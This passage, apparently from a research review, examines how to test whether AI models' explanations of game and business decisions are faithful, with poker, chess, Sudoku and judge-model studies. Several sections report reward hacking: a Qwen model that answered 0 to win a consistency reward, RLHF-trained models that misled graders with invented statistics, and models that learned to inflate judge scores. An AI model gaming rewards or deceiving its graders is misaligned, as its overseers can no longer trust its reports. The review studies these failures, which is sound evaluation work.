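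Equivalent situations are harder to construct outside games. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplies every payoff in a repeated game by ten. This leaves the best responses and equilibria unchanged, but the cooperation rates of five commercial models shifted substantially. For a company, however, a contract ten times as large may be a different decision, because losing the money could bankrupt it. The check is valid only if the payoffs include everything the player cares about.

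Repeating the question is easier, but the result can be hard to interpret. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asks models for their three main reasons in order and measures how many of the three positions change when the same input is repeated. By that measure, a model that gives the same reasons but swaps the top two has changed two thirds of its explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model's decision can vary between runs, so even explanations that give different reasons might each be faithful to the run that produced them. Changing reasons are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they are against advice that presents those reasons as settled facts about the market or the opponent.

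### From reasons to conclusion, and from conclusion to action

An explanation can break down because the recommendation doesn't follow from the reasons, or because the model does something other than what it recommended. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated these failures in Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players combine two private cards with cards that everyone shares. Before acting, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had to write four labelled lines:

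- **Equity:** its estimated chance of winning the hand.
- **Pot odds:** the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call.
- **Rule:** fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.
- **Decision:** fold, check, call or raise.

In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule it had just written out required a raise with any equity above 0.217, but it chose to call. It wrote that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength". A grader can spot the contradiction by comparing 0.42 with 0.217, without knowing the cards or how to play poker well.

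A program computed the true equity and applied a similar rule to get a reference action. Haiku's decision differed from the reference action in 731 of 1,928 readable responses, and Wang could trace the cause in 653 of those.

| Cause | Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision broke the stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

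When Haiku broke the rule, it erred towards caution 99.5% of the time, checking, calling or folding where the rule required a raise. Wang argues that a model unable to compare the numbers would have erred in both directions. In a further experiment, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats cut rule-breaking from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so Haiku could evidently follow the rule more often than it did.

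The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of a cautious temperament than it seems. When nobody has bet, calling costs nothing and the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning, and a player can break it only by being too cautious. The rule was also Haiku's "own" only in the sense that Haiku had repeated it from the prompt. The explanation is still defective because it states a rule that didn't produce the decision, although a sensible player might well ignore such a crude rule and the call with 42% equity may have been good poker.

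Wang describes these checks as independent of the reference action. The comparison between rule and decision is, but the "third" depends on the reference action because it includes only decisions that differed from it. A decision that broke the rule but matched the reference was left out.

The link between conclusion and action was much tighter. When a program read the model's conclusion from the labelled decision line, Haiku acted against it 0.7% of the time. Wang also searched the model's free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the conclusion, which gave a figure of 26.4%. That figure is unreliable because the search often misread sentences that mentioned several options, such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and found no conclusion in about half of the responses.

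If 0.7% was the true rate in the responses the phrase search could parse, about 97% of the responses it flagged were false alarms. Reporting the 26.4% would have attributed the parser's errors to the model. A grader can guard against this by asking for the conclusion in a fixed format, reporting how many responses the program couldn't parse, and checking some flagged cases by hand. But a fixed format can also make a model look more consistent than it is. The decision line came just before the action, so Haiku may have copied the action from that line.

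Using a language model as the judge avoids searching for phrases but introduces other risks. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) has a judge score from 0 to 2 whether the reasoning implies the action, but the prompt labels that score "factual correctness". A judge that took the label literally would give a lower score to a false argument even if it implied the action.

### Adding beliefs about the opponent

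In poker, a reason often depends on what the player thinks of an opponent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, recorded those beliefs along with explanations and actions. Six language models played against each other and five programs with fixed styles, such as one that raised constantly. TriEx collects three views of each decision:

- The first-person view is the player's explanation, written before it acts. It includes labels for hand strength, attitude to risk and main goal.
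- The second-person view is a profile of each opponent, with scores from 0 to 1 for traits such as aggressiveness.
- The third-person view is an audit by a judge model, alongside a fixed program that looks for contradictions and missing claims.

The audits flagged far more explanations as likely rationalisations once players had seen shared cards.

| Betting round | Decisions | Flagged by the program | Flagged by the judge |
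|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 15% | 31% |
| After three (the flop) | 411 | 27% | 61% |
| After four (the turn) | 291 | 33% | 64% |
| After five (the river) | 192 | 39% | 65% |

The program flagged all 278 actions classed as high-risk, which suggests that a large bet was enough to trigger a flag regardless of the explanation. Such bets were more common in later rounds. Without them, the share of actions flagged still rises from about 7% before the shared cards to 15% after the flop and 27% on the river, so bet size doesn't account for the whole increase.

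Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex, but their audit can't distinguish a decline in faithfulness from a decline in correctness. The judge had to give a low hand-strength score if a player called its hand weak but the program rated it strong, even if the player had misread its cards and folded for that reason. Hands are harder to read once shared cards appear, so an increase in such mistakes would produce the same pattern.

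To test whether the opponent profiles affected play, the researchers also changed one score in a profile and left the rest of the prompt the same. Across the models, raising or lowering aggressiveness or risk tolerance changed about 26% of actions. Running the same prompt again changed almost as many. For GPT-4.1-mini, the action differed from the original in about 22–23% of cases whether or not the aggressiveness score had changed.

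Wang and colleagues reply that the changes went in the expected direction, with a consistency of 0.89 for aggressiveness. They don't explain how they counted unchanged actions. If those counted as consistent, only about 58% of the changed actions went in the expected direction. The profiles may therefore have had little influence on play, even when an explanation cites one.

TriEx also compared six judge models. They agreed most on the overall ranking of explanations, and less on whether a player had used its opponent profiles or acted in line with its stated goal. Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with a stricter set of numerical rules (0.29 to 0.39), and even less for strong hands (0.06 to 0.22).

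The judges did best when deciding whether a profile ranked an opponent too high or too low, and all six were right at least 94% of the time. When they scored how well the whole profile matched the opponents' behaviour, the correlation between their scores and the measured match ranged from 0.12 to 0.72. Wang and colleagues conclude that judges are most reliable on categories, then on rankings, and least on absolute scores. The result for categories overstates the judges' ability, though, because the prompt gave them both sets of numbers and the rule for comparing them. They had to compare two rankings, which is much easier than deciding whether an explanation makes sense.

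### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers could train a model to pass consistency checks without making it any more accurate. This has already happened with the simplest kind of check, which samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that match the majority. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), extended training this way made the reward jump while accuracy on new problems collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that ended up answering 0 to science problems regardless of the question. In one case, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose in its reasoning, then answered 0. It received full reward because every attempt gave the same answer.

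Encouraging a model to try different answers may not help. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration treating all answers alike can keep the right answer among the samples but can't overturn a wrong majority. The same training sometimes does improve accuracy, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when it works.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a large enough set of consistent beliefs must be true. When all the false answers in the training text followed a single rule, small models preferred the true answer in only 47% of pairs, no better than chance. Spreading the false answers over many different rules raised the figure by 43 percentage points. The models seem to have favoured the truth only when the errors were inconsistent with each other.

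Forecasting shows how well passing a consistency check predicts accuracy when models haven't been trained to pass it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared contradictions in models' forecasts with their later accuracy. On two sets of questions, models with fewer contradictions tended to make smaller forecasting errors, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. But scores on a general knowledge exam predicted accuracy nearly as well (0.55 and 0.38), so much of the link may reflect overall ability. The correlations also varied by check. A check based on conditional probabilities had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71, while one comparing an event with its opposite had 0.60 and −0.36.

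Paleka and colleagues then adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. They note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several checks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training on real outcomes reduced one measure of contradictions by 15% overall but made contradictions between forecasts for an event and its opposite 46% worse.

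A good consistency score doesn't show that a model is right, especially if the model was trained on the same check. A failed check still shows an error, because two contradictory claims can't both be true, however the model learned to make them. Graders can therefore use consistency to reject explanations rather than to reward them, and keep some checks out of training. Using different kinds of checks also helps. The Qwen model that always answered 0 was perfectly consistent across repeated answers, but comparing its reasoning with its conclusion would have exposed the problem.

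Training for consistency is more defensible when the aim is faithfulness. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) taught a model to imitate biased coins, then rewarded it for stating biases that matched its own flips, which served as the answer key. On coins left out of this second stage, the R² between stated and actual bias rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

A model can most easily be consistent by claiming very little. When Pres and colleagues trained a model to describe how it handles risky requests, it tended to settle on the principle "be safe" for all of them. They had to demand specific rules and add other rewards to prevent this. "Act in the company's long-term interest" has the same defect as a reason for a merger, since it would fit a decision not to merge just as well. Before checking whether an explanation agrees with a model's other statements, a grader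 should ask which decisions the explanation rules out.

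## Human graders and model judges

The most common way to grade an explanation is to have someone read and score it. This method needs no solver, planted cause or changed situation, so it works for a merger as easily as for a chess move. But the score depends on how much the grader knows and how easily the text can persuade them.

### Ways to ask for a score

On an absolute scale, the grader gives each explanation a number or category. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, asked chess players how far they agreed with statements about a comment, for example that it covers every critical aspect of the position. The scale had five points for most statements but three for correctness, which the researchers thought was closer to a yes-or-no matter. Absolute scores make it easy to compare hundreds of texts, but two graders who think equally well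 of an explanation may give it different scores.

A pairwise choice avoids that problem, because a strict grader and a lenient one can still agree on which of two texts is better. The titled players who compared motif explanations worked this way, as did the expert graders for GDPval. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced this test, which has tasks from 44 occupations. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the graders compared a model's work with a person's and rated one as better than, as good as or worse than the other. The drawback of pairwise choice is that when both explanations are false, the better one still wins.

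A rubric defines the criteria that graders use. In Kim and colleagues' rubric, a comment loses marks for relevance if it includes anything beside the point, and for completeness if it leaves out something important. A short comment can therefore be fully relevant but badly incomplete. Without such definitions, two graders may give different scores only because they interpret the criteria differently.

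In blind grading, graders aren't told who wrote each text, but they may be able to guess from its style. In Kim and colleagues' study, comments by people averaged 15.6 words and often contained grammatical mistakes, while those by the best model-based system averaged 28.5 words and read smoothly. The players saw the comments in random order but could probably have guessed where many of them came from.

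### Measuring agreement

Suppose two graders decide whether each of 100 explanations justifies its move.

| | Second grader: yes | Second grader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First grader: no | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 explanations, but some of that is luck. The first grader says yes half the time and the second 60% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the explanations and no to 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so they would agree on 50%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they get from that level towards perfect agreement:

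> kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The titled players agreed on 63% of their shared questions, which gives a kappa of about 0.26 if both options were equally likely.

Kappa matters most when errors are rare. Suppose each grader finds a serious error in five of the 100 explanations, but never in the same ones. They agree on 90% of the explanations, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. Kappa is therefore −0.05, and the grades give no evidence that either grader can recognise an error.

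Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as "yes" against "maybe", and Fleiss' kappa allows more than two graders. No version of kappa measures accuracy. Two beginners who both believe the even-total rule would approve the same Nim explanations and have a kappa of 1.

### Why word overlap failed

Researchers once avoided much of this work by having a program compare each text with one a person had written. Jhamtani and colleagues did this for chess commentary in 2018 with BLEU, a measure that counts the short word sequences two texts share.

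Scoring explanations by their word overlap with a human comment can favour a wrong explanation. In Nim, the human comment might be "Take 2 from the pile of 3, because that makes the binary sum zero". An explanation that wrongly justifies the same move by the even total it leaves has 13 words, and the first nine match the comment exactly. A correct explanation, "Leave 1, 4 and 5, since every binary column then has an even number of ones", shares only the words "binary" and "of" with the comment.

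Jhamtani and colleagues knew that BLEU was a poor guide to human opinion, so they also hired people to rate comments on 100 moves. A rating counted only if the grader answered two chess questions correctly. All the comments were direct descriptions of a move, the simplest category in the collection.

| Source of the comment | BLEU (out of 100) | Judged correct | Move could be inferred | Fluency (out of 5) |
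|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.72 | 91.5% | 92.9% | 4.69 |
| Comment on the most similar past move | 1.28 | 52.1% | 42.3% | 3.72 |
| Neural network with the highest BLEU score | 1.85 | 64.8% | 42.3% | 4.44 |
| Human players | – | 70.4% | 45.1% | 4.03 |

The templates had the lowest overlap with human comments and the best ratings on every question. They did well partly because a template that only describes the move has little to get wrong, so grading for correctness alone favors such cautious comments.

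The graders also rejected about 30% of the comments written by people. Jhamtani and colleagues found that these often referred to the rest of the game, which the graders had not seen. Some of the rejections may therefore reflect the graders' lack of context rather than mistakes in the comments. A grader could reject a company memo that mentions last year's negotiations for the same reason, if the grader knows nothing about them.

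### What skilled readers notice

In Kim and colleagues' study, five players with an average Chess.com rating of 1776 each scored 250 comments, five on each of 50 moves. The table leaves out an older commentary system and converts all scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on an online forum | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
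| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o with engine output | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o with engine output and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

The concepts in the last row are themes, such as king safety, that the researchers detected in the internal signals of a chess network. They told GPT-4o which concepts the move had changed most.

These players found GPT-4o's unaided comments much more fluent than the human ones but much less correct. So they didn't badly confuse fluency with truth, which is a common worry about graders. Asking about fluency and correctness separately probably helped, since a single overall score would have let fluent writing make up for errors about the chess.

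The players' skill still limits how reliable the correctness scores are. The instructions asked them to spend about a minute on each page. With engine output and concepts, the rate of references to illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 0.46 to 0.20, and that of tactical misunderstandings from 0.46 to 0.26. But the rate of errors about long-term advantages stayed at 0.28, and that of wrong verdicts on the move or position rose from 0.32 to 0.34. Club players are least likely to notice these last two kinds of error in a minute, so their true rates could be higher.

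Maiya and colleagues asked experts three questions about each of o1-preview's 20 Sudoku explanations. Two experts rated each explanation, which makes 40 ratings per question. The model dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but they show how much a study's findings depend on how it counts the answers.

| Question | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it justify the solution? | 5.0% | 52.5% | 42.5% |
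| Is it clear? | 7.5% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Does it teach how to solve Sudoku? | 2.5% | 52.5% | 45.0% |

The 5% figure for justification represents two yes ratings out of 40. If "maybe" counted as half a yes, the figure would be 31%. Maiya and colleagues call educational value the weakest point because it got the fewest yeses, but clarity got the most noes and would rank last if "maybe" counted as half. The scores are poor under either method for a model that solved 13 of the 20 puzzles. The experts complained that the model placed correct digits but rarely justified them.

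The educational ratings are also only experts' guesses about how much learners would benefit. The study with students and chess puzzles measured the benefit directly by having the students play.

Graders in all three studies disagreed a good deal.

| Study | Question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Jhamtani and colleagues, two graders | Is the comment correct? | 0.45 |
| | Can the move be inferred? | 0.32 |
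| Kim and colleagues, five graders | Correctness | 0.54 |
| | Relevance | 0.24 |
| | Completeness | 0.24 |
| | Fluency | 0.23 |
| | Clarity | 0.18 |
| Maiya and colleagues, two graders per puzzle | Justification | 0.6 |
| | Educational value | 0.6 |
| | Clarity | 0.4 |

The Sudoku figures are weighted kappas, which are usually higher, so they aren't comparable with the chess figures. Within the chess studies, people agreed most about whether a comment was true. Kim and colleagues conclude that correctness is less open to dispute than relevance or fluency. Their three-point scale for correctness may explain part of the gap, because a five-point scale offers more ways to disagree. Even so, it is odd that studies so often ask graders for one overall impression, which combines correctness with qualities they agree on less.

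### Training on approval

Developers commonly train models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affects the people who grade the results.

In one reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 graders had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was right, and earned twice as much for a correct decision. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

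The researchers did not reward the model for deceiving anyone. For the reading task, they used a reward model, which is a program trained to imitate human ratings. They tried one trained on ratings of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded code that passed two simple tests, because their graders mostly relied on such tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | All grading errors, before and after RLHF |
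|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, graders approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the answers were barely more correct. In the first row, the graders were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

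The graders put in as much effort after RLHF as before, but the text they were grading had changed. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after the model was trained. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which graders caught easily. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One grader accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Training removed some of the contradictions that a consistency check could have found.

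In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct. The model then gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled graders far less often. The likely cause of the misleading answers is therefore the imperfect reward rather than RLHF itself.

The models were small by current standards, and graders with more time or expertise might have done better. But the graders could check against the passage. Someone reading the case for a merger has no such passage and often can't find out later whether the argument was wrong. Wen and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which graders approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy, so a sensible grader would check a confident explanation at least as carefully as a hesitant one.

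### A judge with an engine's verdict

Human grading is slow. Each of Kim and colleagues' players needed about four hours, so the researchers also built GCC-Eval, a judge based on a GPT model. It scores relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, using a separate prompt for each. For relevance and completeness, the prompt includes the engine's score for the move, the expected reply and the two best moves. The clarity prompt contains the position without the engine's output, and the fluency prompt contains only the comment.

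The judge model scores from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model gives 3 a probability of 0.2, 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the grade is 4.1. This captures differences too small to change a whole-number score.

| | Correlation with the players: judge | Correlation with the players: BLEU |
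|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.40 | −0.06 |
| Completeness | 0.56 | −0.25 |
| Clarity | 0.44 | −0.08 |
| Fluency | 0.55 | −0.36 |
| Correctness | not scored | 0.17 |

The judge is clearly better than word overlap. Kim and colleagues call its correlation with the players' scores strong, but that overstates it, since even a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only 31% of the variation in those scores. However, the players agreed so little with each other that no judge could have matched them closely.

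It is hard to tell how much the engine helped, because Kim and colleagues did not run the judge without the engine's output. The judge's scores for relevance and completeness matched the players' scores no better overall than its scores for clarity and fluency did, but this comparison is weak because the qualities are different. A proper test would have the same judge score the same comments with and without the engine's output.

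There is better evidence that a judge of that period needed help with the chess. GPT-4o found the mate in 56% of 1,000 mate-in-one puzzles, and in 98% when the prompt included the engine's best move. A judge that misses a mate in one cannot check an explanation that depends on that mate. Newer models play far better, but they will have the same trouble with lines too deep for them to calculate.

An engine's evaluation of a move also doesn't show whether the reason given for the move is right. One of the printed prompts contains a comment praising a bishop check because it gains tempo, meaning that it forces the opponent to use a move to respond. The engine's output rates the check as the best move and a knight move as about equally good. A judge could use this output to reject a claim that only the check was good, but it would still have to work out whether gaining tempo was what made the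 check good. To assess claims about later moves, a judge needs to be able to run its own engine queries, as the checker that Hebbar and colleagues built can.

The most serious gap in GCC-Eval is that it doesn't score correctness at all. Its scores for GPT-4o's unaided comments show why this matters.

| Source of the comment | Relevance: players | Relevance: judge | Clarity: players | Clarity: judge |
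|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on an online forum | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The players rated GPT-4o's comments and the human ones about equally relevant, while the model judge rated GPT-4o's far higher. The judge may have scored a different sample of moves, which could explain some of the gap. It may also have favoured writing that resembled its own, or simply longer comments, since GPT-4o's averaged 27 words and the human ones about 16. The study can't separate these explanations. Cutting all the comments to the same length would test the effect of length, and having GPT-4o rewrite the human comments without changing their content would test the effect of style.

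Kim and colleagues suggest using GCC-Eval as a training objective in place of human graders. That seems unwise, because a model trained on the judge's scores could raise them without making its comments more correct, much as Wen and colleagues' models did with human graders' scores. The players gave GPT-4o's comments 0.36 for correctness, while the judge gave the same model's comments 0.79 for relevance.

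### Planting faults to test a judge

Agreement with human graders is a doubtful standard for a model judge if the graders are wrong. Several studies from 2026 instead add known faults to a text and check whether the judge detects them.

*C2-Faith* (2026) takes sound chains of reasoning and either replaces one step with something that doesn't follow or deletes steps. Judges were much worse at locating the bad step than at detecting that there was one. They also overrated the completeness of chains with missing steps. Explanations of strategy often omit steps too, like the chess commentary that praised a queen check without mentioning the rook sacrifice behind it. A judge that works out the missing step may not notice that the explanation left it out.

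Research reports are closer to business advice than chess is, because they draw on evidence from many places. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, programs that gather evidence with software tools and write up what they find. The best judges scored 45.7% on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on report quality. Several leading models could spot structural errors in how an agent used its tools, but found it much harder to judge whether the evidence supported its claims. An average score can hide this difference, and a judge that is good at noticing badly formed search requests may still accept an unsupported conclusion.

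Showing the judge more of the reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), judges saw an answer either alone or with the reasoning behind it. Strong judges were fairly selective about what they trusted, but reasoning that looked good could still mislead them.

A high general ranking is not enough reason to trust a model as a judge either. Hong (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities. A model that can't meet a standard may also have trouble recognising work that does, though doing the work and judging it are different skills.

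Planted faults would work for human graders too. In Nim, a grader could receive the binary-sum and even-total explanations of the same move, mixed in with others. Anyone who gives both full marks is not checking the reason. In chess, a researcher could change one claim in a sound comment to make it false, then confirm the error with an engine or the rules. The researcher should report how many faults each grader catches and how many sound comments the grader rejects, because someone who rejects everything will catch every fault. A yes-or-no question is probably best, since the judges in TriEx were more reliable on categories than on absolute scores.

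In an explanation of a merger, a researcher could plant an arithmetic error, a misquoted contract or a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. Planting a bad strategic judgement is much harder, because the researcher would first have to know which judgement was bad.

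## From solved games to open-ended decisions

A grader can count the errors in a model's explanations of Nim, but not in its case for a merger, because nobody knows which judgements in that case are wrong. Based on small solvable environments, Gross and Spieker argue for something like using a model's error count in games to estimate its error count in such decisions. Studies of models' reasoning in poker could suggest the same inference, but none of this work tested it on decisions without a known answer.

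### What might carry over

People who say that game results carry over to open-ended decisions may mean the test method, the judge, the model's habits or the score. Each of these claims depends on different assumptions.

| What carries over | Example | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Test method | Change one fact in a merger case and see whether the advice changes | The grader can make the comparison without an answer key |
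| Judge | A judge that did well on chess comments scores strategy memos | It passes good and bad explanations at the same rates in both settings |
| Habit of explaining well | A model that compares alternatives in poker also does so when setting prices | The habit doesn't depend on the game, and the new setting calls for it |
| Score | "90% correct in games, so about 90% correct in business" | The model makes errors equally often in both settings |

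Consistency checks have the best prospects of working beyond solved games. Fluri and colleagues have already run them on forecasts and bail decisions. Measures that need exact values, such as regret, can't be used for open-ended decisions.

There is some evidence on whether reasoning habits carry over from games. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained a model by having it play games against itself, then looked for the same reasoning patterns in its mathematics. Case-by-case analysis was about equally common in both (72% in games, 71% in mathematics), but explicit expected-value calculation fell from 78% in games to 28% in mathematics. A language model identified the patterns, so the percentages are rough. *SPIRAL* attributes the fall to mathematics having few problems that call for expected values. Business has many such problems, so the habit might carry over better there.

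Some reasoning that works in a game can't be applied to other decisions. *Stratagem* (2026) contrasts listing the cases and comparing their expected payoffs, which works for any decision, with "King usually wins, so bet", which works only in poker. A game test that gives both kinds of reasoning full marks will overstate how well the model can reason outside the game.

### The argument for trusting the score

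Getting from a game score to an error rate for business advice takes four premises:

1. The same model explains in both settings.
2. The quality of its explanations is a stable trait.
3. The game test measures that trait.
4. The open setting adds no new way to fail.

The accuracy of a model's explanations can depend on its tools. GPT-5.4 made far fewer false statements about chess when it had chess tools, but business decisions such as mergers have no equivalent of the chess engine Stockfish.

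Explanation quality doesn't look very stable either. In the prediction test by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, explanations helped readers much more on some datasets than on others.

The closest direct test of transfer from checkable to open-ended tasks is a training experiment. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small Qwen model on the same number of prompts. One copy was rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems, and another for chat replies that a reward model scored highly. The two copies scored almost the same on a mathematics test, at 79.8% and 79.2%, but differed widely on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's open-ended replies with those of a reference model. The mathematics copy won 29.9% of those comparisons and the chat copy won 61.2%.

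Training on mathematics did help with open-ended replies, since the original model won only 4.3%. The gap may also exaggerate the difference in quality, because a model trained to score well with a reward model may be learning to score well with judges in general. Chat replies also differ from strategic explanations. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single trait that a checkable test can measure.

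*Game2Real-Bench* (2026) found similarly uneven transfer in visual reasoning. Showing models a solved toy game before a real-world problem raised their accuracy on constraint reasoning by 4.89 points on average, but lowered their overall accuracy by 1.34 points.

The fourth premise is the least plausible. Suppose a firm can enter a market or stay out. Entering earns 4 million if the rival accepts it and loses 2 million if the rival starts a price war. If both responses are equally likely, entering is worth 1 million on average, and an explanation that recommends entering on those grounds is correct. But if a loss of 2 million would bankrupt the firm, its owners may reasonably prefer to stay out. The rules of a game define what counts as winning, but two directors of a firm may disagree about what counts as success, and then a grader can't mark the recommendation without taking a side.

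A model explaining a business decision can overlook an option or assume a goal without saying so. It has few chances to make either mistake in a game with fixed rules. A rival may also do something the model didn't list, such as buying the firm's main supplier. The outcome may take a long time to arrive, and it may owe more to a recession than to the decision.

### Explaining or remembering

Another drawback of using famous games as tests is that a model may explain a position by recalling what people usually write about similar ones, since books and forums are full of chess advice. The test would then partly measure memory, which would undermine the third premise.

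In the September 2026 workshop paper *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tried to separate explaining from remembering. They used Lunar Lander, a well-known simulation in which a program fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. They collected 44 failed landings and asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain each one from a record of its last steps. In a disguised version of the prompt, they removed the simulation's name and reversed the way the spacecraft's state was described. GPT-5 then judged the explanations, using a human-written one as the reference for correctness.

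With the disguise, explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, while DeepSeek-R1's became more correct. GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 did as well as before or better on the other measures, such as helpfulness and conciseness, so a grader who skipped correctness would have missed the decline.

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues say the pattern fits GPT-5 and Llama relying on memorised knowledge of the simulation. But the name "Lunar Lander" also indicates that the aim is to land, so removing it may have removed information needed for the task. The differences were modest, and the researchers suspect their disguise was too weak to fully suppress memory. GPT-5 also judged its own explanations, and one of the researchers did the only human check.

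A better disguise would keep every rule and change the vocabulary, as the light-bulb version of Nim does. Even that would test only the game side of the comparison, though well-known mergers and their outcomes also appear in training text.

### The mathematics of borrowing a judge

A judge can reject good explanations and pass bad ones. Let *a* be the share of good explanations it passes, *b* the share of bad ones it passes, and *g* the share of explanations that really are good. Its overall pass rate is then

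> p = a·g + b·(1 − g)

and solving for *g* gives

> g = (p − b) / (a − b)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes this correction from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good explanations and 20% of bad ones in a game, then passes 55% of a model's explanations of business decisions. If its error rates are the same for business, half of the business explanations are good, since (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.5. If it still passes 90% of good explanations but passes 40% of bad ones, 30% are good, since (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.3. If it passes 55% of bad ones, there may be no good explanations.

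Knowing one of the two rates isn't enough. If the judge passes 40% of bad business explanations and only 70% of good ones, the answer is one half again.

These rates change between subjects. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B judge the reasoning that a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, had written for multiple-choice questions. The judge saw the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

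| Subject | Passed, when the answer was right | Passed, when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88% | 24% |
| Law | 77% | 38% |
| Biology | 75% | 57% |
| Engineering | 48% | 11% |

The judge, the writer and the benchmark are the same in every row. If half of the engineering reasoning were good, the judge would pass about 29% of it, and a grader who corrected that figure with the rates from mathematics would conclude that only 9% was good. If half of the biology reasoning were good, the same mistake would give an estimate of 65%.

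Correcting one model's pass rate with the judge's error rates on another model's answers can reverse a comparison. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. When Fiedler corrected both models' pass rates using the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers, Gemma appeared to be 21.8 points worse.

A judge will probably pass more bad explanations outside games. A bad chess explanation often mentions an illegal move or a missing piece, which the judge can check against the board, whereas a false claim about a rival's costs looks just like a true one. The model writing the explanation may also have learned what the judge scores highly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against ordinary judge models. As training went on, those judges gave the models higher scores, while a stronger judge began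 to give them lower ones.

In one commercial deployment, *Catching One in Five* (2026) put a judge's recall at about 0.2, so it recognised roughly a fifth of the kinds of failure it should have caught. A near-zero failure rate from such a judge is almost no evidence of how often the system fails. The error rate doesn't have to rise, though. Fiedler's judge passed fewer bad answers in engineering than in mathematics, but it was also much harsher on good ones.

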